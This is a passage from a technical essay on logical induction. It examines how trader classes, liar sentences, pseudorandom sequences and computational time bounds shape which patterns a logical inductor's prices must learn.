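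The market still learns that each of these digits has exactly one value from 0 to 9, though it doesn't learn which. For each n, there are ten sentences, one for each possible value of the digit. If shares in each sentence cost 9 cents, a trader could buy one of each for 90 cents, and the ten shares together would be worth $1 whatever the digit was. In a logical inductor, the ten prices on day n therefore add up to nearly $1 for large n.

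A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *preemptive learning* also rules out the possibility that the market is slow to recognize the sentences as claims about digits. If the price of each sentence will pass through 10 cents on or after day n, on its way to $1 or to 0, then the price is already close to 10 cents on day n for large n.

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies does not cover every sequence that traders find unpredictable. Suppose the first sentence says that the Ack(1,1)th digit of π is even, the next 10 all say that the Ack(2,2)th digit is even, the next 100 all say that the Ack(3,3)th digit is even, and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, and each block makes up about 90% of the sentences up to its end. The share of true sentences therefore keeps rising and falling and does not converge to any frequency p. A reasoner who prices each sentence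 at 50 cents does as well as possible, even though a billion sentences in a row may turn out to be true.

A stronger version of the theorem deals with such blocks by considering only *patient* selection rules. A rule is patient if, for some function f, the total weight it gives to the days from n to f(n) stays below a fixed bound for every n. If f(n) is late enough, the rule can put only limited weight on any one block, so a long block counts for little more than a single coin toss. If the digits are hard to predict, the theorem then implies that the price tends to 50 cents.

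### Sentences about the market's own prices

The example of π depends on an unproved assumption about its digits, but an example using liar sentences needs no such assumption. Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. One can write such sentences using a technique from Kurt Gödel, because the market is a computer program and arithmetic can describe what programs do.

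Every market misprices these sentences by more than 20 cents, however much computation goes into the prices. If the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and should cost $1. If the price is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and should cost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a logical inductor the price of χ_n on day n tends to 80 cents.

If the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true. A trader could then profit by buying n × (0.80 − price) shares on day n, up to a maximum of one, only when the price is below 80 cents. From day 20 on, it buys a full share whenever the price is 75 cents or less, and gains at least 25 cents once the deductive process has established what the price was. By limiting its unsettled holdings, it can repeat this forever at bounded risk. If the price were 85 cents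 or more on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false and a trader could profit by selling them. The price must therefore approach 80 cents.

The trader cannot force the price any closer to 80 cents because its orders must be continuous. On day 100 it would buy a full share at 79 cents, a tenth of a share at 79.9 cents or a hundredth at 79.99 cents. Its profit would be 21 cents, about 2 cents or about a fifth of a cent, respectively, although χ_100 is true at all three prices. The order shrinks smoothly to zero as the price rises to 80 cents, where the truth value of χ_100 changes abruptly. A trader whose order changes more steeply brings the price closer to 80 cents, but its profit is still negligible at prices close enough to 80 cents.

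A trader could instead ignore the exact price and sell a share every day. If the price were always exactly 80 cents, every χ_n would be false and the seller would gain 80 cents a day. If the price were always just below 80 cents, every χ_n would be true and a daily buyer would gain about 20 cents a day. A theorem on *recurring unbiasedness* rules out both cases, because under any selection rule of the kind described above, the average price minus the fraction of true sentences must keep coming back arbitrarily close to zero. Since the price tends to 80 cents, the fraction of true liar sentences must keep coming back arbitrarily close to 80%. At that rate, the seller gains 80 cents on one day in five and loses 20 cents on the other four, so it breaks even.

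In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident in the claim, you have reason to doubt it, because it is true only if your probability is below 80%. If you then come to doubt it, you have reason to believe it again. You end up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will measure your probability as below 80%.

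A program can compute the truth value of χ_n by running the market's program for day n and comparing the price with 80 cents. But no program can do this for every n in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could use it to write down whichever of χ_n and its negation is true. These sentences would form a sequence of theorems, so by provability induction their prices would tend to $1. The price of χ_n on day n would then be close to $1 or $0 for large n, so it could not tend to 80 cents. A slower trader, with time to compute the day's prices before writing its order, could profit from the liar sentences.

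### Markets that know more than their traders

Any market must misprice its own liar sentences. The criterion also allows a logical inductor to misprice the digits of π, but does not require it to. A market can learn patterns that polynomial-time traders cannot detect and still satisfy the criterion.

Some logical inductors do learn the digits. We can build one by running LIA with clocks that give traders enough time to compute the Ack(n,n)th digit of π by day n. These clocks grow enormously fast but are computable, so the construction works. One of the traders then writes down a true sentence about each digit, and for large n the market must price the nth sentence near $1 by day n. Polynomial-time traders cannot exploit this market either, so it is a logical inductor in the original sense.

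This is consistent with the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, because the theorem's selection rules can use the market's prices. In the market just described, a rule that selects sentences priced above 50 cents will select almost only true ones. The sequence is therefore not pseudorandom for this market, so the theorem doesn't apply. The price tends to 10 cents only if polynomial-time programs cannot predict the digits even when they can use the market's prices.

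LIA with polynomial-time traders plausibly meets this condition. None of its traders has time to compute the digits, and the MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. But the search for prices is a very long computation, and the theorem assumes without proof that the resulting prices contain no hint about the digits.

The criterion does limit how quickly a market may become certain. Suppose a market priced every false sentence about these digits at exactly $0 from the start, long before the deductive process refuted them. A trader could then collect a share of each one without risking any money. In the plausible world where all the sentences not yet refuted are true, its holdings would be worth more and more. By the definition, this trader exploits the market, even though all its shares are worthless. A market that knows the digits must therefore keep the prices of false sentences slightly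 above $0 and lower them gradually. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trader to prove that the price of a sentence tends to $0 only if the axioms refute it.

### One secret key, or a new one every day

Whether a logical inductor must learn the output of a *pseudorandom generator* depends on whether the generator's key stays the same. A pseudorandom generator is a cryptographic program that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits. The stream should look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have the key, so generating one seems like an easy way to produce a sequence that no polynomial-time trader can predict. *Logical Induction* does not discuss this example, but the dependence on the key follows from its definitions.

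Suppose someone picks a 256-bit key and publishes the first 1,000 bits of the stream it generates. Let φ_n be the sentence that the nth bit after these is a 1, assuming the key is the first one that produces the published bits. Anyone can write these sentences without knowing the key, but predicting whether they are true may be infeasible in practice.

A logical inductor must nevertheless learn this sequence, because the class of traders contains every polynomial-time program, including one with the key written into it. On day n, this program runs the generator and buys whichever of φ_n and its negation is true. If the generator produces n bits in polynomial time, as generators in practical use do, the trader stays within its time limit. Provability induction then implies that, for all large n, the market prices φ_n correctly by day n. This holds even if nobody knows which program contains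 the key, just as provability induction applies to sequences that nobody knew beforehand to consist of theorems.

A trader without the key could also find it by trying every possible key. There are about 10^77 keys of 256 bits, but this number does not grow with n. A trader that can take n^32 steps on day n has about 10^83 steps on day 400, more than a million for each key.

LIA is certain to learn the stream eventually, but the proof gives no reason to expect this within any period that would matter to a person using the generator. If LIA lists its traders by the length of their programs, a program that contains a typical 256-bit key comes after roughly 10^77 others. The kth trader with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, and for this trader that limit has more than 10^76 digits.

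Now suppose each day has a new key, and the key for day n has n bits. No program can contain all of these keys, because there are infinitely many. A trader would have to find the nth key among 2^n possibilities in polynomial time, using only the published bits. Cryptographers assume this is impossible for a good generator. If they are right, and the market's prices don't help the trader either, the price of the next bit stays near 50 cents.

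The keys have to grow quickly enough for this to work. If the key for day n had only as many bits as n has binary digits, the key for day 1,000,000 would have 20 bits. A trader could try all of the about one million possible keys, because its time limit depends on n itself rather than on the number of digits in n.

The source of the keys also matters. If a polynomial-time program generated each key and then published the start of its stream, a trader could run the same program to obtain the key. The puzzles must therefore come from a program that can write them down without computing their solutions, or from a source of random bits. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could add a random bit to the market each day, but do not develop the idea. Cryptographic assumptions are usually about keys drawn at random, so applying them to a fixed sequence of puzzles requires the further assumption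 that these puzzles are as hard as random ones.

### Which examples depend on unproved assumptions

The example with growing keys depends on P being different from NP. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP consists of those for which a program can check a proposed solution to a yes-instance in polynomial time. A program can quickly check whether a key produces the published bits, so if P were equal to NP, a trader could find an n-bit key in polynomial time. Every logical inductor would then have to learn the stream even with a new key each day.

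P ≠ NP alone would not be enough, however. It means that no polynomial-time program solves every instance of the hardest problems in NP, whereas a secure generator requires randomly chosen instances to be hard. A sequence of sentences also gives the traders only one puzzle for each n. Even if P ≠ NP, each such sequence of puzzles from NP might have some polynomial-time program that solves them all. Ruling this out requires a stronger assumption, E ≠ NE, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for exponential time.

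The other examples don't depend on P ≠ NP. The result about liar sentences holds either way. So does the result about a single fixed key, since breaking the generator would only make the stream easier to learn. The π example depends on a separate assumption about the digits of π, which a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish. A proof that P = NP would not refute it in any obvious way, because the position Ack(n,n) has so many digits that even a method that runs in time polynomial in that number of digits would take far too long on day n.

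P versus NP is one of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, treats it as open and describes cryptographic codes as still unbreakable. According to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*, attempts to settle the problem have mainly shown how hard it is to prove either answer.

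The example with growing keys assumes that at least one generator is secure against all polynomial-time programs. If one generator turned out to be weak, others might still be secure. But a generator can go unbroken for years without being proved secure, and proving even one generator secure against all such programs would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

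## Weaker and stronger classes of traders

If no trader in a class exploits a market, then no trader in any subset of that class does either, so nested classes can be ordered from weaker to stronger. Linear-time traders are also quadratic-time traders, which are also polynomial-time traders, which are also exponential-time traders. A market that no exponential-time trader exploits is therefore a logical inductor, and a logical inductor can't be exploited by any linear-time trader.

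An inductor against a weaker class of traders may not be an inductor against a stronger one. In the puzzles with a new n-bit key each day, an exponential-time trader can try all 2^n keys and predict the stream, so an inductor against exponential-time traders must learn to predict these bits. A logical inductor can keep pricing them at 50 cents if the generator is secure. Some classes are not comparable. For example, exponential-time traders who never look at prices can do computations that polynomial-time traders can't, but polynomial-time traders can respond to prices.

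### Linear and quadratic time

Garrabrant and colleagues do not say which of their properties a market built from linear-time traders would lack, but their proofs give a good indication. Each property's proof describes a trader that exploits any market without that property, so the property holds for every class that contains the trader.

| Property | What the trader does on day n | Steps needed |
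|---|---|---|
| The price of a theorem tends to $1 | writes one simple order | about log n |
| The price of every sentence converges | writes n copies of three equations | about n log n |
| The price of a sentence that the axioms don't refute stays away from $0 | plans n purchases, each at half the price of the one before | about n³ log n |
| Provability induction | checks n earlier sentences, at about n² steps each | about n³ |

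These figures are for the traders in the proofs, and a cheaper trader might do the same job.

The first property holds under almost any restriction on the traders, because a trader that buys shares of a published theorem risks nothing and doesn't need to track its earlier purchases. Even a market guaranteed only against exploitation by linear-time traders gives every decidable sentence the right price in the limit.

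Convergence is harder because it also covers sentences that the axioms never settle. For those sentences the trader has to buy low and sell high, so it must keep track of whether it already holds a share. Because it writes its order without seeing any prices, it has to express its holdings as a formula in all past prices, with three equations for each day. Each equation contains a day number, whose length grows like log n, so the whole order takes slightly more than linear time. The order would fit into linear time if a formula could refer to "the day before" instead of giving the day's number. What linear-time traders can do therefore depends on details of notation that make no difference to polynomial-time traders.

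The same difficulty is worse for provability induction. The trader must keep its unsettled holdings at or below one share, but which sentences it holds depends on past prices, so on day n it checks every earlier sentence. It tests whether the deductive process had settled each one by day 1, by day 2 and so on through day n, and allows n steps for each test. On day 100, that comes to 10,000 steps per sentence and about a million in total.

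Another trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not describe, needs less computation. It divides the days into periods and buys at most one share per period. One long computation runs the deductive process, and a period ends only when this computation has confirmed that every sentence from before the period is settled. The trader therefore never holds more than two unsettled shares, one from the current period and one from the period before. On day n, it runs the computation for n steps to find which period it is in. It also has to write a formula for what it has bought so far in the period, and this formula may mention up to n earlier sentences. If writing each sentence takes about n steps, the order takes about n² steps.

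Provability induction therefore holds for quadratic-time traders, but only for sequences that a program can write down in linear time. This trader needs about n times as long as it takes to write one sentence of the sequence, so if the nth sentence takes n² steps to write, the trader needs about n³. A polynomial multiplied by n is still a polynomial, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues can use the same time limit for the sequences and for the traders.

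A linear-time trader that buys only on the first day of each period does not need the long formula. It can exploit any market that keeps underpricing the theorems on those days, so the price of φ_n must come close to $1 on infinitely many days n. This argument does not settle whether the market could still underprice the theorems on infinitely many other days, or whether a cleverer linear-time trader would prevent it.

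A smaller class of traders also changes how early a market must price sentences well. A logical inductor must eventually have good prices on day n even for the sentence numbered n². If the nth sentence takes n steps to write, a linear-time program can write down the sentences numbered 2n or 50n on day n, but not the one numbered n².

### Lists that stop

The smallest classes worth considering are finite. Suppose LIA stops adding traders after the Nth. The resulting market need not be a logical inductor, but its prices through day N are the same as with the full list, because the kth trader starts on day k. If nobody ever runs the program for more than N days, nobody will see a difference.

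How much stopping the list weakens the market depends on which properties are needed. The traders already on the list still cannot exploit the market, and the limits on their gains are unchanged. Provability induction needs one trader for each sequence of theorems and each margin of error. For example, if the list includes the trader that buys φ_n whenever it costs 90 cents or less, the price of φ_n on day n eventually stays above 90 cents, but ensuring that it stays above 95 cents requires another trader.

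The theorems in *Logical Induction* cover infinitely many sequences and margins, but a finite list of traders can secure only finitely many of them. The theorems no longer show which ones, so someone using such a market would have to work this out from the list. The order of the traders then matters a great deal. A list that starts with traders that exploit simple patterns, or patterns from the subject at hand, will be more useful than one whose first million traders do nothing.

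### Traders who cannot see prices

Restricting the information traders can use also gives a weaker class. If their orders cannot depend on prices at all, each order is a fixed number of shares of each sentence.

Traders who don't see the prices can correct the average price but not the individual prices. Suppose that a market trades sentences about remote digits of π, a tenth of which are true. It prices half of these sentences at 5 cents and half at 15 cents, in an order that is unrelated to their truth and that no trader in the class can predict. A trader who sees the prices can buy at 5 cents and sell at 15, gaining 5 cents per share on average. A trader who doesn't see them gains nothing, because shares bought for 10 cents on average also pay 10 cents on average. For the same reason, traders who don't see the prices can't stop the price of an undecidable sentence from jumping between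 40 and 60 cents forever, as long as they can't predict the jumps.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention a compromise in which traders don't see the prices but can sample truth values. For a sentence priced at 30 cents, each sample comes up true with 30% probability. The market then has to withstand these traders with probability 1. They do not develop the idea, but sampling would make a trader's orders continuous on average, without any rule that requires it. Suppose a trader draws 100 samples and buys a share if fewer than 50 come up true. Its decision changes abruptly at 50, but the probability that it buys changes smoothly with the price.

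### Averaging two logical inductors

Larger classes of traders give markets whose prices reflect more information. One consequence, shown in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, is that averaging the prices of two logical inductors over the same deductive process does not always produce a logical inductor.

The counterexample starts with any logical inductor P over Peano arithmetic. Let χ_n be the liar sentence that is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) is below 50 cents. P's price for χ_n then tends to 50 cents as n grows. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute P_n(χ_n).

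LIA can build a second market, P′, that no trader running in time polynomial in f(n) can exploit. These traders' time bounds are computable because f is, so the construction works. The class includes all polynomial-time traders, so P′ is also a logical inductor. But it also includes a trader that computes P_n(χ_n), checks whether χ_n is true, and buys χ_n if it is and its negation if it isn't. The price of χ_n in P′ on day n must therefore approach $1 when the sentence is true and $0 when it is false.

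| | If χ_n is true | If χ_n is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price in P | about 50 cents | about 50 cents |
| Price in P′ | about $1 | about $0 |
| Average price | about 75 cents | about 25 cents |
| Profitable order at the average price | buy | sell |
| Gain per share | about 25 cents | about 25 cents |

A polynomial-time trader can exploit the average. It sells a share when the price is 40 cents or less, buys one when the price is 60 cents or more, and changes its order smoothly in between. After each trade, it waits until the deductive process has settled the sentence. For large n, it makes about 25 cents on each trade. The trader never computes whether χ_n is true, because it can infer the answer from the price.

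Neither original market has this weakness. The price in P carries no usable information about χ_n, and the price in P′ already reflects everything there is to know about it. The average carries the same information as P′, but a buyer pays only 75 cents for a sentence that the price shows to be true.

The example relies on two inductors of very different strength. A commenter on the post asks whether an average would be safe if the traders in each market could see the prices in the other, but the discussion there does not answer this. The prices that logical inductors reach in the limit do not form a convex set either, because two different sets of prices have uncountably many weighted averages and there are only countably many programs. This argument does not settle the more interesting case of averages with rational weights.

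Like P, P′ misprices its own liar sentences, which are about its own prices. A third market, built against traders with enough time to compute the prices in P′, would learn to price the liar sentences of P′ accurately but would misprice its own.

### A market must outcompute its traders

The trader that can compute whether χ_n is true could also exploit P directly if it were allowed to trade against P. It would gain at least 50 cents whether χ_n is true or false. Suppose it computes that P_n(χ_n) is 49.99 cents. Then χ_n is true, so the trader buys one share and gains 50.01 cents when the deductive process confirms χ_n. If the price is exactly 50 cents, χ_n is false, so the trader sells one share and keeps the 50 cents.

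The continuity rule allows this, even though the trader switches from buying to selling at 50 cents. The rule restricts only how an order may depend on prices that appear in it as unknowns. This trader has already worked out what the price will be, so its order contains no unknowns. The order is either "buy one share" or "sell one share", and each of these is a constant, which is continuous.

Like the earlier traders, this trader waits until the deductive process has settled one sentence before it trades the next, so it can never be down more than 50 cents. Its orders don't depend on unknown prices, so its holdings are always known, and it doesn't need the long formulas and repeated checks of the earlier traders.

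If P ran in polynomial time, this trader would too, and it would exploit P. So no logical inductor runs in polynomial time. The argument works for any time limit that grows at least as fast as n, because if a market runs within that limit, some trader exploits it using only a fixed multiple of the market's time. An inductor against the linear-time traders therefore cannot run in linear time, and the same holds for exponential time. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this bound, although they remark that χ_n is easy to decide for anyone with enough computing power to find its price precisely. The bound doesn't determine how much slower than its traders a market has to be. LIA is vastly slower than its traders, but a better algorithm might not be.

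LIA can simulate its traders even if one of them tries to simulate LIA, because it limits how long each trader runs. On day n, LIA runs the kth program for at most f_k(n) steps, and its own work for the day includes those steps and much else. A program that tries to run LIA through day n therefore runs out of steps before it finds the price, and it places no order that day.

Every market is computable by definition, so without a time limit, some computable trader can run the market's program and exploit it. No market can therefore satisfy the criterion for the class of all computable traders. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of diagonal argument against computable rules for predicting sequences.

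The argument also works with the roles of market and trader reversed. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves, for ordinary assets with positive prices, that for any computable trading rule there is a computable series of prices that moves against every position the rule takes. The MarketMaker in logical induction does something similar, since it can find prices that any given computable trader fails to exploit. The outcome depends on whether the market or the trader is fixed first, because any given computable market or trader fails against some computable choice of the other.

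### Why no program can list the computable traders

No program can list every computable trader. If one could, LIA would produce a market that none of them can exploit, which we have just seen is impossible. There is also a direct proof that no such program exists.

Suppose there were such a list, and consider only how many shares of "1+1=2" each trader orders. For simplicity, assume these orders are constants. Define a new trader that, on day n, orders one more share than the nth trader on the list orders that day.

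| Shares of "1+1=2" | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Trader 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Trader 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New trader | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The new trader differs from trader n on day n, for every n, so it isn't on the list. This holds even when an order depends on prices, because adding one share to the formula gives a different order. The new trader is also computable, since each day it only has to look up one order and add a share, so the list was not complete.

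The same trick doesn't cause a problem for LIA's list of polynomial-time traders. The new trader would still be computable, but on day n it would run the nth trader, and the traders' time limits are polynomials of higher and higher degree. No single polynomial limits the new trader's running time, so it doesn't belong on the list. Every other set of computable clocks also leaves out some computable traders, including the one that computes the resulting market's prices.

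Prices that no program can compute could satisfy the criterion for every computable trader. If LIA had a device that could tell whether any given program ever finishes, then on day n it could check whether the kth program finishes on input n. It would run the program if so, and otherwise treat it as placing no order. The resulting list would include every computable trader, and the rest of the construction would work as before. But the prices would be computable only in the limit, which Mercier and colleagues regard as useless to finite beings.

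### A few bits of advice

A trader doesn't need to compute a market's prices if it receives the information it needs about them as *advice*. In complexity theory, advice is a string of extra bits given to a program. The string depends only on the size of the problem and need not be computable. We can give a polynomial-time trader one bit of advice on each day n. *Logical Induction* does not consider such traders, but the liar sentences show how strong they are.

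For any market, the advice bit for day n can be 1 if χ_n is true and 0 if it is false. The trader writes down χ_n, buys one share if the bit is 1 or sells one if it is 0, and waits until the deductive process has settled the sentence before trading again. It gains at least 50 cents on each trade and never has more than one share at risk. So every market can be exploited by some polynomial-time trader with one bit of advice a day.

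The trader needs a bit only on the days it trades, and those days can be arbitrarily far apart. If it trades on day 10, on day ten billion and then at ever longer intervals, it needs very few bits but still gains 50 cents infinitely often. But a finite amount of advice adds nothing to the class, because a trader's program can contain all the bits, like the trader with a fixed secret key, and the market already has to withstand that program.

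The market loses because the class contains a trader for every sequence of advice, including the one that fits this market. If the sequence were fixed beforehand and the market's program could read it too, LIA could simulate the traders that use it, and they could not exploit the prices. There are also uncountably many infinite bit sequences, so no list could include all the traders with advice.

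### Traders who read the published proofs

The deductive process is one source of information that is fixed before the market. In the original definition, a trader receives only the day number, so it has to run the deductive process itself to get that process's output. Because its number of steps is limited, it may not reach a proof until long after the proof has appeared.

One can change the definition so that a trader receives the published sentences D_(n−1) as input on day n. The trader may then run in time polynomial in n plus the total length of those sentences. The definition of exploitation and the construction of LIA need only small changes.

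This lets us include facts that no program can compute. Suppose a sensor records one bit a day. We can add a symbol S to the language so that the sentence S(n) is true if the nth bit is 1, and have the deductive process publish S(n) or its negation on day n. A trader that reads the published sentences can look for patterns in the sensor's data. Under the original definition, it could access the data only through the prices.

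For purely mathematical sentences, allowing traders time polynomial in the total length of the published sentences can make the class much larger than it looks. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The number of these theorems grows exponentially with n, because there are exponentially many short formulas A, and "if A then A" has a short proof for each. The total length of the published sentences therefore grows exponentially, which gives the traders time exponential in n. A market that these traders cannot exploit is thus an inductor against the exponential-time traders. If the deductive process published only one short sentence a day, the traders would be limited to time polynomial in n.

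### Traders who can ask for today's price

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest letting traders look up the current prices and then place a definite order, instead of writing a formula that calculates the order from the prices. Without other changes, the liar sentences would make the criterion impossible to satisfy, because traders could again switch abruptly from buying to selling.

Bounded oracle induction, the variant in which prices come from a bounded reflective oracle, avoids this problem. A trader can ask the oracle whether the market's probability for a sentence is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten such questions narrow the price down to about a tenth of a cent. But if the probability exactly equals the value asked about, the oracle may answer at random. At a price of exactly 50 cents, a trader who buys χ_n below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will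 sometimes buy and sometimes sell. With the right probabilities, its orders cancel on average, so the randomness replaces the continuity used in the original construction.

Trades also take a different form in this setting. Each day, the trader divides $1 among the possible worlds, and the market divides $1 among them according to its probabilities. If the actual world is x, the trader receives its share for x divided by the market's share for x, so it can never lose more than $1 a day. A trader who copies the market's division always gets exactly $1 back. Suppose the market gives a sentence B a probability of 25%, and the trader puts its whole dollar on the worlds where B is true, in proportion to the market's shares. It receives $4 if B is true and nothing otherwise, which is the same as buying four shares of B at 25 cents each. Selling a share of B works like buying a share of its negation.

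Here too the market needs more time than its traders. If the traders have t² steps on day t and the market looks 2t bits ahead, the oracle has to handle programs that run for about t⁵ steps, including the market's own. That is far less time than LIA's search through lists of fractions takes. But the market saves this time only because the oracle does the hard computation, including determining whether a logical formula can be true.

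The two kinds of traders are difficult to rank by strength. A trader with the oracle can choose at random among a huge number of conditions, and the average of its trades may include a position in every sentence. An original trader couldn't write down such an order in polynomial time, but it can stake more than $1 in a day. Almost all the traders in the proofs of *Logical Induction* have a counterpart with the oracle, but two need to be adapted, and it is still a conjecture that they can be. Another conjecture is that each kind of polynomial-time trader can exploit some market that no polynomial-time trader of the other kind can exploit, which would mean that neither class is stronger.

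## Whether polynomial time is an arbitrary choice

LIA works for any traders that a program can list, so the construction gives no reason to prefer polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it for its convenient closure properties and add that the framework is not tied "to any specific model of computation".

A theorem also supports the view that the choice of polynomial time is a convention. Every logical inductor contains an inductor against exponential-time traders, which one can extract by skipping most of the days.

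### Reading a market on fewer days

Let P be a logical inductor relative to a deductive process D. Let Q be the market whose prices on day n are P's prices on day 2^(2^n), and let E be the deductive process that has published by day n whatever D has published by day 2^(2^n). Then no exponential-time trader exploits Q relative to E. Exponential time here includes any fixed multiple of 2^(n^c) steps for a fixed c, so it covers 2^(n²) and 2^(n³) as well as 2^n.

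| Day n of Q | Same day in P | Steps for a trader that needs 2^(n²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 33,554,432 |

To prove this, suppose that some exponential-time trader T exploits Q. We can turn T into a polynomial-time trader that exploits P. On day N of P, the new trader checks whether N has the form 2^(2^n), as 4, 16 and 256 do. If so, it runs T for day n and copies T's order, replacing every mention of a price on day i of Q with the price on day 2^(2^i) of P. Otherwise, it orders nothing.

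The copy makes the same trades as T at the same prices. On day 2^(2^n), D has published exactly what E has published by day n, so the same worlds are plausible and the two traders have the same net worth in each of them. Between these days, the copy's holdings do not change. D may rule out some worlds, but this adds no new possible values for the copy's net worth. The copy's net worth is therefore bounded below but not above, like T's.

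The copy must also run in time polynomial in N. T may need 2^(n^c) steps, and N is 2^(2^n), so N steps are enough once 2^n is at least n^c. This eventually happens for any c, because raising n by one doubles 2^n but multiplies n^c by only (1 + 1/n)^c, which approaches 1. For c = 3, 2^n exceeds n³ from n = 10 on, where the values are 1,024 and 1,000. A larger constant factor in the time bound accounts for the finitely many earlier days. Rewriting the day numbers adds little time, since even the largest has only about log N digits. The copy is therefore a polynomial-time trader that exploits P, which contradicts the assumption that P is a logical inductor.

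The same proof works for other choices of days. If the traders' limits are only 2^n, 2^(2n), 2^(3n) and so on, it is enough to read P on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the nth day read is day 2^n and each limit is a power of that number. The starting market can also be weaker. If we read an inductor against linear-time traders on these same days, we get a logical inductor in the original sense, relative to the deductive process read on those days, because 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

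Choosing a trader class and choosing how to number the days are therefore partly the same choice. The price lists for days 4, 16 and 256 of P are also the price lists for days 1, 2 and 3 of Q. Polynomial-time traders cannot exploit P, and exponential-time traders cannot exploit Q, although the prices on these days are identical.

The converse fails, because prices on some days don't constrain prices on the others. Suppose a market's prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on form an inductor against exponential-time traders, but on all other days it prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys a share on each of those other days exploits this market. The price of "1+1=2" doesn't even converge, since it keeps jumping between 50 cents and nearly $1.

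### What skipping days does not give

The choice of trader class is more than a matter of how the days are numbered. Skipping days in a logical inductor does not give the right price of the nth sentence by day n of the original market, so there can be a reason to build a market against exponential-time traders instead.

Suppose that polynomial-time traders cannot predict the next bit in the earlier puzzles, which use a new n-bit key each day. A market built directly against exponential-time traders must price the nth bit correctly by day n, for all large n. The theorem ensures only that P prices it correctly by day 2^(2^n). For n = 5, these deadlines are day 5 and day 4,294,967,296. Reading P only on days that are powers of two shows that it must price the nth bit correctly by day 2^n, for all large n. For a 100-bit key, that is still about day 10^30.

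By day 2^(2^n), the deductive process D has normally already published the answer. Trying all 2^n keys takes somewhat more than 2^n steps, and a proof that writes out the whole computation has a length polynomial in the number of steps. In the standard example, D has by then published every theorem with a proof of at most 2^(2^n) characters, and for large n this proof is far shorter than that. So Q prices these puzzles correctly only after the solutions have appeared. A market built against exponential-time traders relative to D must price them correctly when D has published only theorems with proofs of at most n characters.

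The theorem thus uses a faster deductive process as well as faster traders. Q can still price sentences with even longer proofs well before E proves them. But getting good prices on the daily puzzles before D solves them requires a larger trader class.

The comparison looks different if we count computing time instead of days. A market that withstands exponential-time traders needs more than exponential time to compute its prices for day n, and in that time a program for P might reach a much later day. How much of the larger class's advantage would remain depends on how fast each market can be computed, which is an open question.

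### The case for polynomial time

Complexity theorists commonly treat a problem as feasible exactly when some program solves it in time polynomial in the length of its input. This is the *Cobham–Edmonds thesis*. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, trace it to two papers from the 1960s by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds.

Edmonds found an algorithm for pairing up as many points of a network as possible, using only existing connections. The only earlier method was brute-force search. He explained that his algorithm was an advance because its running time "only grows algebraically" with the size of the network. Cobham observed that addition and multiplication have polynomial-time methods, and that the class of polynomial-time problems stays the same under many changes to the machine.

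Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) points out that neither of them claimed feasible computation must be polynomial, and that both cautioned against equating the two. Ladha and colleagues similarly think that the general arguments for the thesis make polynomial time a plausible and stable choice, but not a necessary one.

One of these arguments is that polynomial time doesn't depend on the details of the machine. A Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on tapes. With several tapes, it can check in about n steps whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, but with one tape it needs about n². In general, a one-tape machine can reproduce T steps of a machine with several tapes in about T² steps. A machine with several tapes can reproduce T steps of a random-access machine, which is closer to an ordinary computer, in about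 T³ steps. Squaring or cubing a polynomial gives another polynomial, so all these machines have the same polynomial-time programs. A logical induction criterion for linear-time traders, by contrast, would have to specify the machine as well as the notation for orders.

Another argument is that polynomial-time programs can be combined into larger programs that also run in polynomial time. If two programs take f and g steps, running one after the other takes f + g steps, and running the second at every step of the first takes about f × g. Both totals are polynomial if f and g are, and the running time also stays polynomial when the output of one program is fed into another. The traders in *Logical Induction* rely on this property when they check all their old purchases before placing a new order.

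However, these two arguments do not favor polynomial time over *quasi-polynomial* time, which allows n^((log n)^c) steps for any fixed c. Quasi-polynomial time is also independent of the machine and closed under the same combinations, but it includes programs too slow for any polynomial limit. On day n = 1,024, for example, n^(log n) is about 10^30 steps, using the base-2 logarithm.

Ladha and colleagues note that the polynomial-time functions are the smallest class that contains all quadratic-time functions and is closed under these combinations. A smaller trader class gives a weaker criterion, so polynomial time gives the weakest criterion under which traders can combine quadratic-time programs freely. This is a principled reason not to choose a smaller class, but it gives no reason to avoid a larger one.

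### Slow polynomials, day numbers and the speed of proof

A trader that takes n^100 steps on day n is not efficient in any practical sense. Complexity theorists answer the same objection by saying that such large exponents rarely matter. Problems that need n^100 steps exist, but mathematicians construct them to be that hard. Once someone finds a polynomial-time method for a problem of real interest, others usually lower the exponent. Ladha and colleagues give the example of linear programming, finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The first polynomial-time method had an exponent of 4, and the best one now has about 2.38. For factoring polynomials, the exponent fell from 8 to about 3.

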